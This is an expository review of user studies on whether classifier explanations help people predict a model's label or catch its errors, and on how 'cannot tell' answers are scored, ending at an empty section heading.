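# Whether explanations that reveal a model's label make people cautious or falsely confident

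## What people are asked to do in a study of explanations

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers learn to do this from examples, and they store what they learn as a large set of numbers that no one can interpret directly. Researchers therefore add explanations to show people what a classification is based on. Many explanations also let a reader work out which class the program chose, even when that class is hidden. This does little harm when the program is right. When the program is wrong, a reader who can infer its answer from the explanation might notice the mistake, or might become more confident in the wrong answer. User studies have found evidence of both effects.

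### Labels and explanations

Every input has two labels. The model's label is the class that the classifier (the "model") assigns to it, and the true label is the class it actually belongs to. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) write the model's label for an input $X$ as $g(X)$ and the true label as $f(X)$, so the model makes an error when $f(X) \neq g(X)$. With two classes, one can picture the inputs as points on a sheet of paper, and $f$ and $g$ as two lines that each divide the sheet into the two classes. The model's errors are the points between the lines.

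"Explanation" has no such tidy definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked only that it put things in terms a human can understand, and conceded that nobody had a formal definition. In practice, participants in user studies mostly see one of four formats:

- A heatmap colours the parts of the input that counted most towards the model's label, such as pixels in a photograph or words in a review.
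- Similar examples are other inputs that the model treats as close to this one.
- A list of attributes names features that the model did or did not detect, such as "striped chest". (An attribute is any feature with a human name. Some papers call it a concept.)
- Free text gives reasons in ordinary sentences.

Attribute lists are often used to explain bird classifiers, because most people can see a bird's markings without knowing its species. *Where is the Model Looking At?* (2020) describes explanations built from the three attributes that contributed most to the label. For one photograph, the list included a white back, the feature that best separates the Sooty Albatross from the Black-footed Albatross.

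The formats differ in how much they reveal about the model's label. A heatmap over a bird's chest marks where the model found its evidence, but a reader may still not know which species that evidence favoured. An explanation that names several attributes often leaves little doubt for anyone who knows which attributes go with which species. Some explanations contain the answer. LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model around a single input with a weighted sum of features, comes with a predicted probability for the class. Hase and Bansal (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that a person who sees that number has almost nothing left to predict.

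### Three tasks

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 user studies of explanations and sorted the studies' measures by what participants had to get right: the model's label, the true label, or whether the model had made an error. They knew of no quantitative behavioural measure outside this scheme. The three tasks look alike on a screen, often with the same picture and explanation, so it is easy to mistake a result from one for a result from another.

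In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's label. Doshi-Velez and Kim specified that the person gets an input and an explanation and must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, 200 people looked at graphs of artificial time series with some stretches highlighted and guessed whether a simulated AI would put each graph in class A or class B. They learned the AI's answer after each of the first 20 guesses, but not after the next 20. Their score was the share of the last 20 guesses that matched the AI's answers.

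Baer and colleagues used artificial data partly so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. With familiar material, a person can ignore the explanation and simply name the true class. If the model is right 80% of the time, that person will score 80% at forward simulation while learning nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by choosing test items on which the model was right half the time, so that naming the true class would score only 50%. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only items the model got wrong, so naming what was really in the picture was always incorrect. Their participants had to guess which wrong label an image classifier had produced, such as "shower curtain" for a picture of a bathroom with no curtain in it.

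In an error-detection task, the person sees the model's label and judges whether it is right. *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, a 2023 paper on ambiguous images, used a version of this task without explanations. People saw an image, a candidate label such as "Athlete" or "Child", and a machine's verdict on whether that label applied. They were asked "Did the machine correctly predict the label?", and those who answered no also chose a reason for the error. A study of explanations adds an explanation to this screen and checks whether people's judgements change.

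The third task is closest to how people would use a classifier at work. The person makes their own decision and can use or ignore the model's label and any explanation that comes with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran this task and forward simulation on the same 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. One group answered the question "What will the AI decide?", while the other saw the AI's recommendation and gave their own answer about the fat.

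The researchers showed the forward-simulation group the true fat content on the screen. For one plate, the AI listed avocados and bacon among the ingredients where the photograph showed apples and beets. To predict the AI's answer, participants had to reason from the avocados and bacon and ignore both the photograph and the true fat content. For someone deciding about the fat themselves, the same list was a warning that the AI might be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues compared ingredient lists with similar examples and found that people predicted the AI equally well with either format, but differed by format in how well they resisted its wrong recommendations.

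Detecting the model's errors and making one's own decision can be the same task. As Chen and colleagues note, when there are only two classes and people can see the model's label, rejecting that label means choosing the other class. The tasks are separate when there are 200 bird species to choose from, because someone can be quite sure the label is wrong and still have no idea what the bird is.

### One photograph, two answer keys

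A pair of sparrows makes the difference concrete. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked people to sort photographs into two species, Le Conte's sparrow and Savannah sparrow. Some participants saw six boxes under each photograph, one per attribute, coloured blue if the model had detected the attribute and grey if it had not. A warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides pointed to Le Conte's. A crested head, a white throat and a striped chest pointed to Savannah. The model's label stood below the boxes. (The model was a concept bottleneck model, a design that computes the label from the detected attributes alone.)

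The researchers drew from a pool of 20 photographs, including two of Le Conte's sparrows that the model had labelled "Savannah". If the label on one of these two is hidden, and the Savannah boxes are blue and the Le Conte's boxes are grey, a reader who works from the boxes will correctly infer that the model chose "Savannah". The reader will not yet have judged whether the model is right.

| Task | Question to the reader | Correct answer for this bird |
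|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Which label did the model give? | Savannah |
| Error detection | The model's label is "Savannah". Is it right? | No |
| Own decision | Which species is this? | Le Conte's |

Participants' answers can be scored against either the model's label or the true label, and in error detection, participants judge whether the two agree. When the model classifies a photograph correctly, the labels are the same, so it is impossible to tell from a score on those photographs which label a participant had in mind.

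The reader in this example can get to "Savannah" without looking at the photograph, using only the boxes and a note of which attribute points to which species. To catch the mistake, the reader has to look at the bird's chest and check whether it has stripes. That check could have worked in this study, because Bogani and colleagues kept only photographs in which all the relevant parts of the bird were visible. When they fed the correct attributes into the last stage of the model, it labelled all 59 test photographs of the two species correctly, so its errors came from attributes it had misdetected.

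### Two expectations

When an explanation makes the model's label easy to infer, people might treat that as a reason to believe the label. There are reasonable arguments both for and against expecting this.

Researchers hope that explanations will let people check whether a system's reasoning is sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim gave this as a large part of the motivation for the field. The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its classifications, eight right and two wrong, and asked whether they would trust the classifier in the real world. Ten said yes. After the students saw explanations that highlighted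 the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

That is a big shift, but the conditions favoured it. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, anybody would recognise the flaw once it was pointed out, and the students were judging the classifier as a whole rather than a single label. In a contrasting example from the same paper, an image classifier labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and the explanation highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues remarked that an explanation like this increases trust in the classifier even though the label is wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably. That extra trust may be fair for the classifier in general, but it is a problem for a person who needs to know what kind of guitar it is.

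The less hopeful view, which draws on psychology, is that any coherent reason makes a claim more believable. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people had to explain or imagine some possibility, and found that they afterwards expressed more confidence that it was true. He argued that people do the task by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and judging how well it fits the evidence, and that any task requiring this assumption should be enough to raise confidence. Working out a label from a list of attributes looks like such a task, because the reader assumes the label is "Savannah" and finds that it fits the white throat and striped chest.

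Koehler was writing about explanations that people produce themselves, but Tešić and Hahn say research consistently finds that giving people an explanation of something also raises their confidence in it. Gallée and colleagues (2024) drew on the same psychology in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* to interpret why participants tended to be more confident in a wrong model when they were given more explanation.

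Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 people advice on used-car prices from an AI that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. They arranged the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no sign of accuracy. People who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, but seeing them disagree made no difference to what people did.

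Researchers have not settled on either view. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites an image study in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate a system's accuracy, and a stock-price study in which explanations helped people estimate whether outputs were correct. It also cites later work in which explanations made people more willing to accept errors.

The effect of an explanation probably depends a good deal on what the reader already knows. Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation derived from the model can improve a person's grasp of $g$, but can't by itself improve their grasp of $f$, or of where the two differ, because that requires some knowledge or intuition about the task. The students knew that snow in a picture doesn't make the animal a wolf. Someone who has never heard of a Le Conte's sparrow can still check whether a bird's chest is striped, if the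 stripes would be visible to them and they think to look. A person with neither the knowledge nor a way to check has only a neat argument for the label "Savannah".

Both views predict much the same response to correct labels, which is that people will accept them. They differ only on wrong labels, where the hopeful view predicts more rejections, or more "cannot tell" answers if the study allows them, and the other view predicts more acceptance and more confidence. Wrong labels are usually the minority of what participants see, such as six of the 24 plates in the experiments of Buçinca and colleagues and two of the ten birds that each participant sorted in the study by Bogani and colleagues. An overall accuracy score is therefore based mostly on items for which the two views predict much the same response.

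## How correct, wrong and "cannot tell" answers are counted

Researchers who look separately at the labels a model got wrong still have to decide how to count "cannot tell" answers. The same set of answers can make an explanation look helpful or harmful, depending on that choice.

### Three shares and a threshold

Give people a set of items and sort their answers into three piles. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $w$ the share that are wrong, and $u$ the share that are "cannot tell" (some studies write "unsure" or "not sure"). Every answer goes into one pile, so

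$$c + w + u = 1.$$

What counts as correct depends, as before, on whether the task is forward simulation, error detection or the person's own decision.

Coverage is the share of items on which people give a definite answer, $1 - u$. Accuracy among definite answers is $c/(c+w)$, which is what researchers report if they drop the "cannot tell" answers. This number can be very misleading on its own, because someone who answers only one question in a hundred and gets it right scores 100%.

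An alternative is to keep all the answers and penalise wrong ones. The penalised score is $c - \lambda w$, where $\lambda$ is the number of correct answers needed to offset one wrong answer. A "cannot tell" answer scores zero.

This score implies a rule for when to answer. Suppose a person thinks their best answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Giving it earns 1 with probability $p$ and loses $\lambda$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected gain is $p - \lambda(1-p)$. That beats the zero for "cannot tell" only if

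$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is 50% for $\lambda = 1$, 75% for $\lambda = 3$ and 90% for $\lambda = 9$. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so with $\lambda = 1$ a person trying to maximise this score would never gain by saying "cannot tell".

In practice, answering "cannot tell" often has a downside too, such as having to pay for a second opinion. If each "cannot tell" carries a penalty of $\kappa$, the threshold drops to $(\lambda - \kappa)/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 3$ and $\kappa = 1$, it is back to 50%.

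Unless researchers tell participants how much a wrong answer counts against them, each participant has to decide how sure to be before answering. Two people with the same knowledge can then differ a lot in how often they say "cannot tell".

### An invented example

Suppose people see 100 wrong labels. They can reject each one (the correct answer), accept it (the wrong answer) or say they cannot tell. One group sees no explanation, a second sees explanation A and a third sees explanation B. All the numbers are made up.

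| | Reject | Accept | Unsure | Accuracy among definite answers | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 40 | 30 | 43% | −10 | −90 |
| Explanation A | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% | 10 | −30 |
| Explanation B | 45 | 50 | 5 | 47% | −5 | −105 |

Accuracy among definite answers is slightly higher with B than with no explanation, and B also leads people to catch 15 more errors. But people who see B accept 50 wrong labels, compared with 40 for people who see no explanation.

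Both things can be true because B leaves few "unsure" answers. On balance, 25 unsure answers have turned into 15 rejections and 10 acceptances. These extra answers are right 60% of the time, so they raise the average, which was 43%. At that success rate, they raise the score only if $\lambda$ is below 1.5, which is why B beats the baseline in one score column and loses to it in the other.

Explanation A changed 20 answers from "accept" to "unsure" but didn't help people catch any more errors. A researcher who counted only rejections would therefore conclude that it had no effect. The change could be very useful if people who are unsure go on to check the label.

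### Adding labels that were right

So far A looks like the cautious option, but a group that had stopped trusting the model would produce the same row. To tell the difference, we need to know how the same people respond to right labels. We can add 100 right labels and compare two versions of A that have identical results on the wrong ones.

| | 100 wrong labels: reject / accept / unsure | 100 right labels: reject / accept / unsure | Discrimination $d'$ | Bias $b$ |
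|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 / 40 / 30 | 10 / 70 / 20 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| A, cautious version | 30 / 20 / 50 | 10 / 66 / 24 | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| A, distrustful version | 30 / 20 / 50 | 10 / 47 / 43 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Explanation B | 45 / 50 / 5 | 17 / 78 / 5 | 0.77 | −0.39 |

In the cautious version, people accept 20 fewer wrong labels and 4 fewer right ones. In the distrustful version, they accept 23 fewer right ones, so they have only become less willing to accept labels in general.

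The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from radar research in the 1950s. The idea is that each label leaves a person with some degree of trust in it. Right labels produce more trust on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the person accepts whatever falls above some line. Discrimination is the distance between the curves, or how well the person can tell right labels from wrong ones. Response bias is the position of the line, or how willing the person is to accept labels in general. If $a_R$ and $a_W$ are the shares of right and wrong labels that people accept, then

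$$d' = z(a_R) - z(a_W), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(a_R) + z(a_W)\right].$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. A positive $b$ means reluctance to accept.

By this measure, only the cautious version of A makes people better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The distrustful version shifts their threshold for accepting a label without improving this ability, and B does the same in the opposite direction. Because people can also answer "unsure", there are separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting a label, and B moves them closer together. People who see B therefore almost never answer "unsure", although they judge labels no better than people who see no explanation.

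With $\lambda = 3$ and half the labels wrong, as in the table, distrustful A scores higher than no explanation. Most studies and most uses involve better models than that. If the model is right 90% of the time and people behave at the same rates, the scores per 100 labels are about 27 for no explanation, 29 for cautious A, 12 for distrustful A and 14 for B. Cautious A scores only slightly higher than no explanation because only ten of the 100 labels are wrong.

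### Leaving out what people cannot infer

Few real studies report enough to fill in a table like that. Some remove the "cannot tell" items before they compute accuracy. The clearest case is *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a different Chen from the one behind *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* studied language models that answer a question and then explain the answer in ordinary sentences. A person reads the question, answer and explanation, then tries to infer how the model would answer a related question.

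In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also call pork belly hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it was not.

A reader may also be unable to infer anything. Chen and colleagues write $h(x')$ for the answer that a person infers for a new question $x'$, and set $h(x') = \bot$ if the explanation doesn't settle it. Let $C^*$ be the set of new questions that people can infer an answer to, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Then

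$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o_{x'}\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is accuracy among definite answers, and it has the weakness described above: an explanation that settles very little can score very well. The second measure is meant to guard against that:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x', x'' \in C^* \\ x' \neq x''}} \alpha(x', x''),$$

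where $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are. An explanation is general if it lets people infer answers to questions that are unlike one another. That is close to coverage without being the same thing, since an explanation that settles only two questions gets a high generality score if the two have little in common.

The researchers had language models write related questions that a reader should be able to answer confidently from the explanation. But for a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, people could infer an answer to only about 59% of these related questions.

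Annotators also disagreed about when they could infer an answer. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the new question asked whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought they could infer the answer because the explanation showed that the model compares lifespans. Others said they couldn't because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues tried to define the judgement more precisely by asking whether the explanation logically entails an answer, with common sense allowed for missing facts. Agreement was still moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

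On the yes/no questions, precision ranged from 77% to 84% across the two models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So when readers felt able to infer the model's answer, they were still wrong about one time in five. Whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the answer made no clear difference.

The researchers also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01, compared with 0.39 between two people's plausibility ratings). A plausible explanation is apparently no safer to draw inferences from than an implausible one. Generality did not correlate with precision either.

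*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the two measures to longer texts, where nobody can predict the exact output. The researchers split each explanation into small units of information. For a news summary, a unit might be that the summary should include the key event. They counted a new input as inferable only if every unit applied to it, so their rule, rather than participants' uncertainty, determined which inputs were excluded.

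For news summaries, 74 of 76 new inputs passed. For medical advice, 52 of 90 passed, and most of the failures matched between 40% and 80% of the units. Precision, the share of expected units that appeared in the model's output, was 0.81 to 0.89 for news and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. The medical advice precision applies to little more than half the inputs, which isn't apparent from the precision figure alone.

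### Scoring how sure people are

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, kept every answer and weighted it by confidence. A correct answer scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unconfident, a wrong answer scored −1 if confident and −0.5 if unconfident, and "no preference" scored 0. They then averaged the scores for each of the nine explanation methods.

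This is the penalised score with $\lambda = 1$ and unconfident answers counted at half weight. It would make a poor incentive. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right scores $2p - 1$ on average if confident and half that if unconfident, so whenever this average is positive, claiming to be confident doubles it. The score is more useful as a description of what people did, though an average near zero could come from people who declined to choose or from people who were confidently right and confidently wrong equally often. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also plotted the distributions of scores, which helps to distinguish the two cases.

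In one task, participants saw three fragments of a text that an explanation method had picked as evidence for the model's label, and had to say what class the text most likely belonged to. The texts were Amazon reviews (positive or negative) and scientific abstracts (computer science, mathematics or physics). Half the model's labels were wrong, though its confidence was at least 90% for every one. For the wrongly labelled texts, a method earned points when participants named the same wrong class as the model.

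The reasoning was that a convincing explanation of an error shows developers where a model is weak. But participants were answering a question about a text they could see only part of. A score of 1 on a misclassified text means that someone was sure of something false. LIME, the best method in this task, averaged 0.64 on the misclassified texts in both collections, close to its 0.74 and 0.75 on the correctly classified ones, so the three words it showed usually led people to make the model's mistake. Some other methods scored close to zero on misclassified reviews, which was better for readers even though it counted against the methods as explanations.

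### A box to tick

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treated an explanation as a message from a classifier to a layperson. The message succeeds if the layperson can recover the model's label from it. Their success rate over $N$ items is

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\!\left[\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\right]\!\right],$$

where $C(x_n)$ is the model's label for item $x_n$, $E$ produces the message, $L$ is the layperson's guess, and the double bracket is 1 if the two match. There is no third answer in the formula, so everyone has to guess.

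Each message was a handful of words from a film review, shuffled into a word cloud, and annotators had to say whether the review was positive or negative. Some messages were very ambiguous. One contained "brilliant", "slow", "nothing", "recommended" and "good", but the review had called the film "nothing brilliant" and not highly recommended. The researchers therefore added a checkbox for annotators who had answered but weren't sure.

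The box revealed differences that the success rate had hidden. Three methods tied at 89.25% on film reviews, but their unsure rates were 5%, 9% and 23%. How much this matters depends on which answers the annotators were unsure about, which the two percentages don't show. For the method with 23%, annotators were right every time they felt sure if all the wrong answers were among the unsure ones, and 86% of the time if none were. For the method with 5%, the range is only 89% to 94%.

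On a harder task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, annotators were unsure 31% of the time on average. With one method, the rate was 65%, and annotators matched the model's label on 58% of its items. They seem to have had some idea when a message was useless.

The method with the 65% figure had done best on film reviews. Treviso and Martins had trained it so that a reader could recover the model's label, and on reviews it produced short, blunt messages such as "great excellent". People's answers matched the model's label 96.75% of the time, but the true label only 89.25%. They ticked "unsure" on 12% of items.

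That gap of 7.5 points can only come from reviews that the classifier got wrong. If $e$ is the share of such reviews and $f$ is the share of them on which people gave the classifier's label, the gap equals $e(2f - 1)$. The classifier was wrong on about 8% of the full test set. If the 200 reviews in the human study were typical, people repeated nearly all its errors. For the method with 23% unsure, which explained the same classifier, the gap was 1 point and people repeated a little over half. These figures are rough because they rest on about sixteen misclassified reviews, but people were most likely to repeat the classifier's errors with the method that best revealed its label. They also named the true label most often with that method, because the classifier was usually right. The annotators saw only the words, so they could not check them against the review.

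### "Can't tell" as an answer of its own

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) reported the number of correct, wrong and "can't tell" answers before and after an explanation. Participants watched two programs play the video game Space Invaders. One couldn't detect its own ship, though it scored about as well as the other. Participants said which program had a malfunction or answered "can't tell". They then studied 20 game screens with explanations and answered again.

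Each explanation showed a game screen next to an altered one on which the program would have made a different move. For one group of 30 people, the researchers generated the altered screens to be as close as possible to the originals. For another 30, they retrieved the nearest match from 25 million recorded screens, but it was often not very close.

| | Wrong | Correct | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
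| Generated screens, before | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| Generated screens, after | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Retrieved screens, before | 9 | 19 | 2 |
| Retrieved screens, after | 9 | 14 | 7 |

The generated screens worked however the answers are counted. With the retrieved screens, correct answers fell from 19 to 14, "can't tell" answers rose by the same number, and wrong answers didn't change. Olson and colleagues concluded that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one, but the drop in correct answers could easily be chance ($p = 0.14$). If it is real, confusion may explain it, since several participants wrote that the screens had confused them. The retrieved screens didn't mislead the group as a whole, but they didn't make it usefully cautious either, because people gave just as many wrong answers.

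Offering a "cannot tell" answer is of limited use if the results don't report it separately. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) showed 43 people photographs in which only the region ranked highest by an explanation method was visible. They asked "What is this object?" and offered four classes and "Not sure" as answers. Accuracy was 91.7% for the best method and 81.6% for the worst. Those figures alone don't show whether the remaining 18.4% of answers for the worst method were wrong or "Not sure", a difference that matters to anyone worried about false confidence. Prabhakaran and colleagues call the task forward simulation, although participants named the object and the correct answer was its true class.

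### Whether to make people answer

One argument for removing the "cannot tell" option is that people use it so differently. Some choose it at the first doubt and others hardly ever do, as the disagreement about turtles and sharks suggests. An explanation might also change how willing people are to commit to an answer without changing what they know, as B does in the invented example. If everybody has to answer, a change in willingness can't be mistaken for a change in accuracy.

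The other argument for requiring an answer is that letting people abstain can make a narrow explanation look too good. Suppose an explanation settles 5 items out of 100 and doesn't help people with the rest. If they abstain on the rest, their accuracy among definite answers is 100%. If they must choose between two classes and guess at random on the other 95, they score about 52.5%, which is a much fairer measure of the explanation. Hase and Bansal required their participants to answer every item for this reason.

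A forced answer looks the same whether or not the person believes it. The invented example shows how much information this can hide. The table gives the number of wrong labels accepted out of 100, first with "unsure" as an option and then without it, under two assumptions about what unsure people do when they have to choose.

| | "Unsure" allowed | Forced, unsure people toss a coin | Forced, unsure people go along with the model |
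|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Explanation B | 50 | 52.5 | 55 |

If unsure people toss a coin, the gap between A and B shrinks from 30 acceptances to fewer than 8. If they defer to the model, A appears to do nothing and B appears to protect people from errors, though people's beliefs are the same in every column. The study by Olson and colleagues would have had the same problem. If the seven people who answered "can't tell" had tossed a coin instead, wrong answers would have risen from about 10 to 12 or 13, and the retrieved screens would have seemed to mislead people.

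People who cannot tell which class is right can realistically guess by deferring to the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran another task on texts for which the model gave its label a probability below 70%. Participants saw the label, the model's probabilities, and fragments for and against the label, and had to name the true class. The researchers removed the "no preference" option from this task, reasoning that people could rely on the probabilities if the fragments didn't help.

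For Amazon reviews, LIME's fragments scored 0.50 when the model's label was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. Words picked at random scored 0.53 and −0.43. Every method scored below zero on the misclassified texts in both collections. Random words did about as well as real explanations, so most of these answers probably reflect the displayed label. The scoring can't separate participants who believed the label from those who had no other information to use. The confidence ratings help only a little, since an unconfident wrong answer still counts as wrong.

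Treviso and Martins came close to a design that avoids the choice. In such a design, everyone answers and can also mark their answer as unsure, which requires one extra box on the screen. If researchers publish four counts (right and sure, right but unsure, wrong but unsure, wrong and sure), readers can treat the unsure answers as either guesses or abstentions. Researchers have to report these counts separately for cases where the model's label is right and cases where it is wrong, or caution and blanket distrust will again look alike.

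## Whether explanations help people predict the model's label

The hope for caution and the worry about false confidence both rest on the assumption that people can work out the model's label from an explanation. Forward simulation tests this assumption directly. Researchers ran such tests before 2020, but they didn't separate the explanation's effect from everything else that helps people guess the label.

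### The first controlled tests

Hase and Bansal tried to isolate that effect. They balanced right and wrong labels, made people answer every item, and kept the explained items separate from the test items so that nobody could get the answer from an explanation. They also measured how well each person could predict the model before seeing any explanations.

Thirty-two undergraduates, all with some training in computer science or statistics, completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. Some tests used sentences from film reviews, which a model had labelled positive or negative. Others used records of adults, which a model had labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The forward simulation test had four steps:

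1. The student studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's label.
2. The student predicted the model's label for 16 or 32 new items, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicted the model's label for the same new items again.

In a second test, counterfactual simulation, the student saw an item with the model's label, and an altered version of the item, and predicted the model's label for the altered version. The student then repeated the task with an explanation of the model's label for the original item.

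Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME. Of the others, Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the label, Prototype gives a similar example, Decision Boundary lists small edits that would change the label, and Composite combines the other four.

Before seeing the explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the model's labels for reviews and 71% for the records. LIME raised accuracy on the records by 11 points, and Prototype raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. No other change was clearly different from zero. On forward simulation alone, the changes ranged from −2.6 to +5.7 points, and any of them could be due to chance.

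Even the two successes are weak evidence, because the researchers made 20 comparisons at the 5% significance threshold, which would produce about one false positive on average if none of the methods worked. But most estimates had a margin of error of 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

One of the failures shows why a true statement about a model may not help people predict its label. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model switched to negative. Anchor's explanation of the original label was the single word "bittersweet". That explanation applies only when the word is present, and the edit had removed it. After seeing explanations, people gave only 7 correct answers out of 13 on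 this item, and no method improved their accuracy over the first round.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with anywhere from a 2.9-point fall in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise.

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang found that people guessed an image classifier's wrong labels less accurately when they saw heatmaps. They showed 150 online workers images with their true labels and five options, which were the model's wrong label and four others picked at random from about a thousand classes. Some workers also saw five heatmaps for each image. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without heatmaps and 73% with them, but the two conditions used different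 images and many workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 images in both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy was 73% without heatmaps and 63% with them.

Nearly all of that drop came from one kind of error. On 112 of the 200 images, the model had confused two things that look alike, and there the heatmaps lowered accuracy from 84% to 66%. These images should be easy without help, because the other four options are random and a worker can usually pick the one that most resembles the object. The heatmaps may have distracted people from this strategy. On images where the model had apparently looked at only part of the object, accuracy rose from 52% to 57%, which could be chance. Workers saw all five heatmaps on one page, and they might have done better with a single good one.

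### Where heatmaps helped

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, pointed out that Hase and Bansal's students always saw the explanations in the second round, on items they had already tried. Improvement from practice could therefore look like an effect of the explanations. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and assigned each person to only one condition. Participants completed three sessions, each with five training images and seven test images. They saw the model's labels and heatmaps for the training images but not for the test images, and they could look back at the training images during the test.

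Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method, and a seventh saw none. An eighth group saw heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the model. This group controlled for the possibility that any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention.

The researchers scored each method by the ratio

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(h_K(x) = g(x)\right)}{P\left(h_0(x) = g(x)\right)},$$

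where $g(x)$ is the model's label, $h_K(x)$ is the guess of someone who trained on $K$ explained images, and $h_0(x)$ is the guess of someone who trained on the same images without explanations. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. They repeated the experiment with three pairs of classes, and the table gives accuracy in the last session.

| | No heatmap | Unrelated heatmap | Six real heatmap methods |
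|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

The researchers had trained the model for huskies and wolves to rely on the background, much as the inventors of LIME did. Three explanation methods clearly helped people predict its labels, and the best had an average utility of 1.34 over the three sessions. Three methods also helped with the leaves, though the best utility was 1.13. None helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues concluded from the results for unrelated heatmaps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on leaves, people who saw those heatmaps did slightly better than people who saw no explanation.

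The three cases differ in how much a person can learn from being shown where to look. A heatmap that marks the snow makes the rule obvious, but one that marks a fox's ears doesn't show which ear shape counts towards which species. Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the foxes were the most alike. This is a correlation across three datasets, so it is suggestive at best. If the idea is right, a list of attributes should help more than a heatmap in cases like the foxes, because it names the property as well as the place.

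Colin and colleagues also compared how useful the heatmaps were to people with their scores on a popular automatic measure of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects what the model used. Heatmaps that scored higher were no more useful, and perhaps slightly less. But the six methods also differed in complexity and appearance, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

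### Accuracy and confidence in 2026

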